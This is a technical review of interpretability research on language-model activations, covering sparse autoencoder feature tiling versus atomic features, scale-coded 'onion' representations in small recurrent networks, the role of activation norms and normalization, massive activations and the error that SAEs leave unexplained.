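With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features, and the most common curve eventually takes up about a third of the latents. Even one curve can cause the problem. In one simulation where every other feature was a single direction, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

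Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of real features. Michaud and colleagues first trained SAEs on points spread over spheres of six to eight dimensions, all at the same distance from the centre. $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. This is the capture solution, with one latent for each direction along each axis.

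A likely reason is that each latent has a fixed threshold. If a latent becomes active when the dot product with its direction exceeds 0.8, it responds to points of length 1 within 37 degrees of that direction, to points of length 2 within 66 degrees, and to points of length 0.5 not at all. So it can't respond to the same stretch of the curve at every intensity. Engels and colleagues found that intensity varies around the weekday circle, and Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

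They also looked for latents crowded close together in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. If thousands of latents tiled one curve, many of them would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens, so they weren't tiling a curve. SAEs for an image model had more near-duplicates, but these may be copies of the same latent.

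Their estimate of $\alpha$, roughly 0.5 to 0.7, doesn't help much. It is based on how often latents are active in two of the Gemma SAEs, where the measured frequencies fall as about $i^{-0.57}$ and $i^{-0.74}$. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow.

Runaway tiling is therefore possible in theory, but language models show little sign of it. The dilution in Llama is a milder problem, though it shows that real SAEs can use many more latents on a curve than the toy experiments suggest. Those experiments trained each SAE on a single shape. In a language model, a latent can respond to a position on a curve combined with something else. For example, some of Haiku's character-count latents respond to the character count combined with the line width.

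### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend single directions as a network's units. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of directions from a list of $M$, with at most $K$ active at once, and prove that this list is the only efficient one. A dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly cannot use fewer than $K$ directions per input. If it has the same $M$ and $K$, it must be the same list, possibly in a different order. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it must use at least $2K$ of them for some inputs.

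Their illustration is a vocabulary with a single word for "tree by a sidewalk". The word saves space when a tree and a sidewalk appear together, but describing a tree alone takes two words, "tree by a sidewalk" and "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once each appears without the other. Peng and colleagues call the directions on the unique list "atoms".

An SAE with fewer than $M$ latents can't learn every atom, but a second theorem shows that it still learns the most common ones if it has the right sparsity and its loss is close to the best possible. Such an SAE with $m$ latents is certain to learn any atom that is more common, by some constant factor, than all the atoms after the $m$-th most common put together. This guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-1.5}$, the number of atoms it covers is an unknown constant times the cube root of $m$,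 which is about 50 for $m = 131{,}072$. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

The theory predicts that latents in a small SAE should reappear in larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different text should share latents for whatever the texts have in common. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. They counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

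About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. Matching latents by which texts activated them, instead of by their directions, gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Principal components from the same collections shared at most 15% and typically about 1%, so the overlap between SAEs isn't just a result of similar text.

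This seriously challenges the view that dictionaries are arbitrary. In the largest SAEs, about 11,000 latents, or 8%, also had a counterpart in the other embedding model with a correlation of at least 0.7.

### Why latents split

As an SAE grows, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. Peng and colleagues explain this splitting as a temporary stage, although it looks like evidence that no level of detail is the right one. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet in the data is a cat or a dog. An SAE with one latent for these atoms learns a mixture of all three, which is active for every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no single latent is active for every pet. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so the general latent returns.

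They found this pattern in latents for words beginning with "a". In the SAE with 512 latents, the "a" latent was active for 96% of test words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the figure fell to 24% because a new latent that mixed "ab" with some "a" was active for most of those words instead. With 131,072 latents, it returned to 95%.

However, the larger SAEs could also use 128 latents per input instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs also use 128, the dip disappeared. Too strict a sparsity limit may therefore cause more of the splitting than too small a dictionary does. Either way, the "a" latent was missing because of the SAE, so its absence doesn't show that the network lacks such a feature.

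The theory also offers an explanation for circles. Peng and colleagues chose 12 latents related to months and recorded their strengths for all 366 dates of the year. The principal components of these strengths formed a shape like the one in the original embeddings, even though the calculation did not use the latents' directions. Eight colour latents gave a similar result for hues. The researchers picked these latents by hand, so the result shows only that atoms could produce a curve. Bhalla and colleagues would also expect tiling to produce 12 latents that become active in turn through the year.

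### Where the two accounts conflict

Both accounts explain why different SAEs learn different features. Bhalla and colleagues say that a curve can be divided in many equally good ways, so changing an SAE's random seed or size changes the pieces it finds. Peng and colleagues say that an SAE reliably finds only the most common atoms and fills the rest of its dictionary with mixtures. The accounts support opposite advice about training larger SAEs. If atoms exist, researchers should train larger SAEs with the right sparsity, but if curves are the units, a larger SAE may only divide them more finely.

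The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover tiled curves. It requires any $2K$ directions in the dictionary to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. A plane contains at most two such directions, so the condition fails if three or more latents cover a circle in a plane and an input can use at least two latents. Uniqueness fails too, because the circle's latents would reconstruct it equally well if they were all rotated by the same angle. The theorem also requires every set of $K$ features to occur together somewhere. That may be nearly true of whole passages, which can mention almost any combination of topics, but it is less plausible for a single token in the residual stream.

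The matching test has a related weakness. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart. If a large SAE has four latents spaced evenly around a circle, any direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. A smaller SAE's latent in that plane would then match one of the four, however the two SAEs divided the circle.

Peng and colleagues also ran a stricter version that counts a pair only if neither latent has any other possible partner. This excludes latents that finely tile a curve, because each would resemble several others. The share of latents that different training collections had in common barely changed, at 25% to 57%, so most of the shared latents can't be tiles of this kind. Their examples fit this result, since John Coltrane, mechanical bearings and trade tariffs are not obviously points on a scale. Atoms could be the right account of concepts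 like these even if years and hues lie on curves.

### Adding an adjective

If latents are separate terms in a sum, adding a concept should leave the existing latents active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this in language models with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They recorded which latents were active at the noun and checked how many were still active after they added one to five adjectives. In a toy model with known features, wide enough SAEs kept nearly all of the original latents active and added new ones.

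In real models, across 200 series of phrases, adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between about 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, and more switched off with each added adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so these sets of latents don't behave like lists of an object's properties.

Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for the lost latents that would preserve the simple picture. One is interference from the adjective's direction, which they argue is too weak to explain the size and pattern of the losses. The other is absorption, in which a more specific latent replaces a general one, as "pet plus cat" replaces "pet". If absorption were the cause, SAEs designed to reduce it should have lost noticeably fewer latents, but they showed much the same trends.

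Some of the missing latents may have switched off correctly. A latent for "noun directly after *a*" should not be active in "a yellow shovel". Many others were still present elsewhere in the computation. In the middle layers of one small model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. Losses on this scale are still hard to explain under the atomic theory, unless many of these SAEs' latents are still mixtures. We would expect such losses if an adjective moved the activation along a curved surface from one latent's range into another's, but Bolik and colleagues did not test for that.

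### What could tell atoms from pieces of a curve?

As a dictionary grows, latents that are pieces of a curve should become narrower, so neighbouring ones should point in increasingly similar directions. Latents that are mixtures should instead separate into atoms, so related ones should become less similar. For words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity between latents fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072, as the atomic theory predicts. But initial letters don't form a scale, so there was no reason to expect them to lie on a curve.

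The same measurement would be much more informative if it were made on years or hues in a residual stream, using SAEs of several sizes, several random seeds and a generous sparsity limit. If the concept consists of atoms, the number of latents should level off as the SAEs get larger, and their directions should agree closely across SAEs. Hue is an especially good test because a colour wheel has no natural starting point, so arbitrary cuts could fall in different places each time.

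Agreement alone would not rule out a curve, since some curves have landmarks, such as the start of a line of text or the first day of a month. We would also need to check whether the latents can vary independently, which Haiku's character-count latents can't. If hue latents are atoms, a model should treat two distant hue latents active at full strength as two colours, both present.

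## Can the size of an activation carry information that its direction does not?

The atom and curve accounts disagree about directions, but both assume that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept. A network can also use length to tell two different things apart. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks that encode a token's position in a sequence by the size of its representation. Nobody has yet shown that a transformer does this. The transformer experiments of 2026 mostly concern the total length of the activation vector, which is a different kind of size.

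### Three meanings of "magnitude"

"Magnitude" can mean the strength of a single feature, which the linear picture already includes as intensity.

Size can also mean the norm of the whole activation vector, which combines every feature present. A vector with two perpendicular features at strengths 3 and 4 has norm 5, and so does a vector with one feature at strength 5. An informative norm wouldn't contradict the linear representation hypothesis, because the feature strengths already determine the norm.

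Finally, different sizes of activation along the same direction can represent different things. Only this case clearly conflicts with the view that features are linear, because the direction then has no fixed meaning.

### Networks that store order as scale

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A GRU processes one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in one hidden vector. During repetition, each token the network produced became its next input.

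The researchers tested three hypotheses about how the hidden vector stores the sequence. The first was that each position has its own linear subspace. To test it, they learned a rotation that divides the vector into one block per position, swapped blocks between two sequences and checked whether the network then repeated exactly the mixture of tokens that the swap should produce. The second was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the third was that all positions share one space and differ in scale.

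For the third hypothesis, they learned a vector $\mathbf{e}$ for each token and replaced the token at position $j$ by computing

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{s}_j\odot(\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}}-\mathbf{e}_{\text{old}})$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden vector, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\mathbf{s}_j$ is a learned scale that depends on the position, mainly through an exponential term.

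| Hidden units | Accuracy on the task | Swap by position | Swap by pair | Replace at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Large networks therefore do have a subspace for each position, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. In the two smallest networks, only the scaled replacement works. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of storage an "onion representation" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, receives that token back as input, and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the next token's contribution as the largest.

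The gates that control how much of each new token enters the hidden vector fit this account. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units close sharply at different positions, so each group of units stores a different part of the sequence. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close together gradually, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before.

The scaled replacement is not conclusive by itself, because it learns a separate scale for every unit and so can also change the direction of a token's vector from one position to the next. This extra freedom probably explains why it also works in large networks.

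Probes provide stronger evidence. In networks with 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences from the hidden vector, and a nonlinear probe that predicted all the tokens at once recovered 4%. A probe that repeatedly found the token with the largest magnitude and subtracted it from the vector recovered 97%.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use the onion to save space. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30. But lack of space can't be the whole explanation. When they trained networks of the same size without feeding the outputs back in, the networks solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences. The feedback makes peeling possible, and small networks that have it seem to learn the onion rather than a linear code.

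### Why a linear probe fails

Suppose a network stores two tokens by writing the first at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1, and the directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are perpendicular. To find out whether b is second, we might read the vector along $\mathbf{b}$:

| Sequence | Stored vector | Reading along b | Is b second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | $1.1\mathbf{a}$ | 0 | no |
| a, b | $1.0\mathbf{a}+0.1\mathbf{b}$ | 0.1 | yes |
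| b, a | $0.1\mathbf{a}+1.0\mathbf{b}$ | 1 | no |
| b, b | $1.1\mathbf{b}$ | 1.1 | yes |

As the reading rises, the answer goes from no to yes, back to no and then to yes again, so no single threshold works. Choosing another direction doesn't help, because the two strengths always add up to 1.1, which puts all four vectors on one straight line. A linear probe's score rises or falls steadily along a line, so it can cross a threshold only once.

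Reading in steps works. For "b, b", the network detects b as the dominant direction and subtracts $1.0\mathbf{b}$, which leaves $0.1\mathbf{b}$ for the second token. With longer sequences, the scales must shrink fast enough that the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. In Csordás and colleagues' simplified model, each scale is 0.4 times the one before, so the later tokens add up to at most $0.4+0.16+0.064+\cdots\approx 0.67$ of the current one. The ninth token's scale is only about 0.0007, but all five models they trained this way repeated every test sequence correctly.

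The stored activation is still a sum, in which "a first" contributes $\mathbf{a}$ and "b second" contributes $0.1\mathbf{b}$, whatever else is present. A matrix acts on each contribution separately, so the method of analysing weights that Olah wanted to protect still partly works. But a direction no longer has a fixed meaning, since scaling down "b first" gives "b second". In the comments under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author wrote that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of linear directions would count against the strong hypothesis. The small GRUs seem to have such a mechanism.

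Sparse autoencoders would also have trouble with onions. The usual sparsity penalty lowers each strength by $\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda$ above 0.2 even an ideal SAE would miss a token at scale 0.1 and leave it in the remainder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that works more like the peeling decoder. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats this on what is left. Each step is a linear reading, but what remains after a subtraction depends nonlinearly on the original activation. On "a, b", this SAE would find a at 1.0 and then b at 0.1. But on "b, b" it would find b once, at 1.1, and a researcher would have to work out that 1.1 means b is both first and second.

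### What normalization removes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula that Llama models use to rescale the residual stream before each layer:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Every output has the same length, $\sqrt d$. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first. Both versions then apply learned adjustments, which a researcher can fold into the next layer's weights.

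Normalization removes a vector's overall length but keeps its proportions. The vectors $1.0\mathbf{a}+0.1\mathbf{b}$ and $2.0\mathbf{a}+0.2\mathbf{b}$ become identical, but $1.0\mathbf{a}+0.1\mathbf{b}$ and $0.1\mathbf{a}+1.0\mathbf{b}$ remain different, so the order of two different tokens survives. Normalization could even help the network recover the tokens one at a time. Once one layer has subtracted $1.0\mathbf{a}$, the next normalization step scales the remaining $0.1\mathbf{b}$ up to full length. But "b, b" would look the same as a single b unless the vector also contained a component of fixed size for comparison.

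The norm can still matter, because normalization applies only to the copy of the stream that a layer reads. The layer adds its output to the unnormalized stream. If that output has length 1 and is perpendicular to the stream, it turns a stream of length 2 by 27 degrees but a stream of length 10 by only 6 degrees. The longer the stream is, the less the outputs of later layers change its direction, for outputs of a given size.

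Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions can occur in transformers too, since language models are also short of dimensions, but they did not test this. One reason to doubt it is that a transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it has less need to store a whole sequence in one vector. Another is that a network can read an onion's contents only in order, which suits repetition but few other tasks.

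### Is the norm informative about concepts?

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes were trained to detect truthfulness, toxicity and, in two datasets, positive sentiment. One set of probes used the original activations, another used activations rescaled to length one, and a third used only the length, or norm, of each activation.

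Rescaling the activations hardly changed the probes' accuracy. For sentiment in short film reviews, the probes on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B were right 92.5% of the time on the original activations, 92.4% on the rescaled ones and 53.4% on the norm alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and probes on the norm alone were right between 45% and 58% of the time. The norm was no more useful in Gemma 2 9B, even though it varies far more from text to text there than in the other models.

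This is good evidence that the norm adds almost no information about these concepts, but it doesn't show whether models use size as a label. Rescaling an onion representation keeps the proportions between its layers, and a linear probe couldn't read them before or after the rescaling. These concepts also don't involve order or position, where a scale code would be most useful.

Aparin and Gaintseva also changed the norm while steering. They rotated each activation to a chosen angle with a concept's direction, then multiplied its length by between 0.9 and 1.2. The length had little effect on how well the steering worked, but it did affect perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. When the cosine between the activation and the concept's direction was 0.7, perplexity was 152 times its normal value at the original length and 84 times when the vector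 was 20% longer, so the model was badly damaged at both lengths. At a cosine of 0.3, the damage was mild and the same change in length made almost no difference (1.71 times normal perplexity at the original length and 1.69 times at the longer one).

They suggest that a longer vector can carry more information besides the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, because lengthening the whole vector doesn't change its proportions, so the next layer receives the same input. More likely, the change in length alters how much weight the later layers' outputs have.

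*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment that replaced a model's activation with a target vector at various lengths. Accuracy depended far more on the vector's direction than on its length. It fell only when the vector was a quarter of its usual length, which the paper attributes to the vector being too small to have its full effect.

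### Rotating and rescaling Pythia's activations

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, argue for a larger role for the norm. They compared two ways of disturbing the activations of Pythia-410M, a small language model. One turned each vector in a random direction without changing its length, and the other changed its length without turning it. Both moved the vector by the same distance. They applied both changes to every token in layers 8 to 15, where the vectors typically had norms of 15 to 25.

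Turning the vectors damaged next-token prediction more than rescaling them did, increasing the loss about 43 times as much for a distance of 1 and about five times as much for a distance of 5. Rescaling did more damage to subject–verb agreement. The model normally preferred sentences like "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs" 89.5% of the time. For a distance of 5, this fell to 69.1% after rescaling and 87.9% after turning.

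Vardhan and Teja conclude that an activation's direction and magnitude have partly separate roles, with direction guiding attention and magnitude helping with syntax. Their evidence is that restoring the original attention outputs undid 28% of the loss from turning activations and 15% of the loss from rescaling them. Restoring the original LayerNorm outputs undid 14% of the loss from turning and 30% of the loss from rescaling.

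If rescaling an activation harms the model's performance, the model depends on the activation's norm, but the norm doesn't necessarily store information. Changing the norm changes the size of what earlier layers wrote relative to what later layers add, which can disrupt a calculation even if no component reads the norm.

The evidence that the norm stores syntax is a correlation of 0.142 between a token's norm and its depth in the sentence's parse tree, which is about 2% of the variance. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, but random changes to the norm would weaken its correlation with anything. A word's depth also depends on its part of speech, which a probe on the norm alone identified 29.7% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. A probe on direction alone got 81.6%, and adding the norm raised this only to 82.3%, so the direction already carries most of the part-of-speech information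 in the norm.

It is also strange that turning the vectors left agreement almost intact, because it made the model much worse at predicting text. At a distance of 5, turning them raised the loss from 4.1 to about 7.9, and so the perplexity from 61 to about 2,600.

The results carry over poorly to other models. Turning was again much more harmful to prediction than rescaling in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, but in OPT, restoring attention helped more after rescaling than after turning, the reverse of Pythia. In TinyLlama-1.1B, rescaling by small distances damaged prediction about five times as much as turning. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is responsible, because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. But both discard the activation's overall length, so the type of normalization can't fully explain the difference on its own.

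### Neurons that lower confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a clearer case of a transformer using the norm. It studies neurons in the last layer that have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. Their outputs lie almost entirely in directions that the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

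These neurons work through the final LayerNorm. Suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 3 and puts the best token's logit 3 above that of its only rival, giving the best token a probability of 95%. If a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4 in directions that don't affect the logits, the total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalization then shrinks the part that does affect them to three-fifths of its former size, so the logit gap falls to 1.8 and the best token's probability to 86%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

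Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by fixing each neuron's activity at its average, once letting LayerNorm's divisor change in response and once holding it constant. Holding the divisor constant removed much, and in some cases most, of the confidence-regulating neurons' effect on the loss, but made little difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found confidence-regulating neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that GPT-2 models without LayerNorm still contained these neurons, but that the neurons could no longer affect confidence through the divisor.

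A researcher who looked only at each neuron's direct contribution to the logits would miss this mechanism. It is still consistent with linear storage, because the neurons write along particular directions and a probe could measure their strength along them. But it also lets one feature change the effect of all the others by changing the divisor they share.

### Massive activations

The largest activations in transformers occur on a few tokens, usually the first token of a text and sometimes punctuation or line breaks. A few entries in these tokens' vectors are hundreds or thousands of times the normal size, and researchers call these entries massive activations. The same tokens are often attention sinks, meaning that many attention heads give them a large share of their attention regardless of the tokens' meaning.

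Sun and colleagues traced how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, write the huge values, which stay in the residual stream until late blocks add their negatives. In Llama 2 7B, the size of each huge entry is roughly proportional to the square of the input's component along one trigger direction. A token's position matters much more than its meaning, since over 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produced massive activations when they came first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the huge values appear within a single layer and that the vector's direction is stable from then on.

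Normalization turns this size into a direction. If a vector has 4,096 entries, one of them 2,000 and the rest around 1, its norm is about 2,001, and RMSNorm multiplies every entry by $64/2{,}001$. The large entry becomes about 64 and the others about 0.03. The token's other features remain in the residual stream, but the next layer receives them at about 3% of their usual size. Attention heads therefore receive nearly the same input from all such tokens and can use them as a fixed place for surplus attention.

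Attention sinks can arise without extremely large activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalization. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and their measure of attention sinks was 46%. Adding another normalization step to the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 and left the measure nearly unchanged at 45%. Replacing normalization with a function that limits each entry separately cut the largest activation to 153, and the measure rose to 61%. The models predicted text about equally well.

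Massive activations resemble a size code in one respect, since whether they appear depends on the size of a single number. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they appear once one entry in the input to a particular MLP is large enough or, in some models, small enough. But there is only one threshold, so a single linear reading can tell which side of it the entry is on. In the GRUs' onions, by contrast, the same token can be present at several scales at once, and the network has to subtract the larger copy before it can read the smaller one.

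## How much do sparse dictionaries leave unexplained?

The remainder is the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. It would include rare features, poorly tiled curves and the fainter layers of onion representations. SAEs for language models typically leave between a fifth and a third of the variance unexplained, and making them larger helps less and less. Part of the remainder is easy to predict from the activation, which gives some clues about its source. But the usual measure of the remainder's size can make it look hundreds of times smaller than it is.

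### Measuring the remainder

The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, compares the SAE's error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) explains that an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than using the average activation for every token, and that a bad enough SAE can score above 1. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU.

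Suppose the activations take four values equally often: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their average is zero, and each has a squared length of 10. An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate and ignores the second has a squared error of 1, so its FVU is 0.1. It explains 90% of the variance but loses all the information in the second coordinate. If the first coordinate were 100 or −100 instead, the same error would give an FVU of about 0.0001.

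In real models, massive activations make SAE reconstructions look more complete than they are. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten language models and found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If it accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained outside it is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported fraction. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

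The problem hardly affects Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of SAEs that supply much of the evidence below. For these, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the main direction was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU.

### A floor under the error

If the remainder consisted only of features that the SAE had no room for, a large enough dictionary would remove it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested how the error falls with size at OpenAI. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models up to GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. For a fixed $k$, the error of an SAE with $n$ latents followed a power law plus a constant:

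$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) \approx A\,n^{-b} + e$$

In the published fit for GPT-4 with 32 active latents, $A$ is about 1.49, $b$ about 0.16 and $e$ about 0.20. The formula then gives an FVU of 0.30 for 16 million latents, of which 0.20 is the constant. A dictionary 70 times as large, with more than a billion latents, would halve the other 0.10, lowering the total only to 0.25. Without the constant, the same dictionary would leave 5% of the variance unexplained. The constant therefore matters much more than the current error to anyone who expects larger dictionaries to explain the remaining variance.

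Gao and colleagues did not expect the formula to need a constant, but adding one made it fit substantially better. They suggest that activations may contain some other kind of structure. In the extreme case, this would be unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress. They also trained SAEs on random Gaussian data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the scaling exponents as roughly 0.04 for the random data and 0.26 for GPT-2's activations. At those rates, a dictionary ten times as large cuts the error by 9% on random data and by 45% on GPT-2's activations. A mixture of the two kinds of data would produce an error curve that seems to level off but is still falling very slowly.

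The constant is therefore an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has proved this much error is unavoidable. It can't be an absolute limit, because an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation and so reconstruct everything with one active latent per token. Gao and colleagues note that such a dictionary would be perfect but completely uninteresting. The constant also depends on $k$, the number of latents that may be active. In Gao and colleagues' formula, it falls from 0.20 to 0.18 when $k$ rises from 32 to 128.

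### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They used Gemma 2 (2B and 9B parameters) with Gemma Scope SAEs, and Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope SAEs. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, and kept about 247,000 activations.

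They then fitted the best linear prediction of the remainder from the original activation:

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}$$

where $B$ is a matrix and $\mathbf{c}$ a constant vector. They fitted $B$ and $\mathbf{c}$ on 150,000 activations and tested them on the others. Depending on the SAE, the prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the remainder. It did worse for SAEs with more latents and for SAEs with more of them active at once.

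The example with four activations shows why such a simple formula can predict what an SAE gets wrong. The remainder there is always the second coordinate, so a matrix that keeps that coordinate and deletes the first predicts the remainder perfectly. A high score therefore means that the SAE consistently misses part of some subspace.

Shrinkage alone doesn't seem to explain why a linear map can predict the remainder, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. SAEs tend to make their reconstructions too small, and Gemma Scope's are about 10% too short. If an SAE returned 90% of every activation, a linear map could predict the missing 10% without finding any neglected subspace. But the predicted remainder would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

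### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the remainder linear error and the rest nonlinear error. These names describe how the error relates to the activation, so nonlinear error can come from linear features. Suppose a single feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the SAE has the right direction but detects the feature only above strength 1. The remainder then equals the feature's strength up to 1 and is zero above that. The best straight line explains only 20% of the remainder's variance, so most of this error is nonlinear even though the feature is a single direction.

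The two parts behaved differently as dictionaries grew. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fitted formula for the total error as

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

which comes to 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. At the smaller size, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal. As the dictionary grew, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, both on average and on individual tokens. The nonlinear error was also roughly constant in layer 12 of the smaller Gemma. In other layers it fell somewhat with dictionary size, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

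Engels and colleagues assume that the nonlinear error would stay constant in larger dictionaries. The total error would then level off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain. They attribute the linear error that disappears as dictionaries grow to features that the smaller SAEs had not learned.

The nonlinear error was constant only at a fixed sparsity, and it fell when more latents could be active. This leaves open whether the error comes from the network or from the limit on active latents.

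Larger SAEs also had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so when the SAEs differed greatly in size. If most of the error on each token came from one or two missing features, a larger SAE would remove it on tokens where it had learned the right feature and leave it unchanged on others. The results fit better with SAEs of every size sharing a large part of their error. Including the amount of nonlinear error on each token reduced the variance the prediction left unexplained by up to 5%.

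### Predicting how large the error is

The squared length of the remainder is even more predictable than its direction. A linear probe on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in this squared length in most layers, but less in the first and last few. Except in the earliest layers, the probe did much better than simpler predictors such as the token's identity or the activation's length.

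A linear probe can predict a vector's squared length, even though squared length isn't a linear quantity, if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features that each have a fixed strength when present. Suppose the remainder contains two such features, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 4. A probe that weights the first direction by 3 and the second by 4 outputs 9 when only the first feature is present, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are, which are exactly the squared lengths. Engels and colleagues argue that a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular features should behave roughly this way.

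They found that a linear probe predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, that of the linear error well, and that of the nonlinear error less well. They take the first result as support for the linear representation hypothesis, and the last as a sign that the nonlinear error isn't just a sum of features the SAE has yet to learn.

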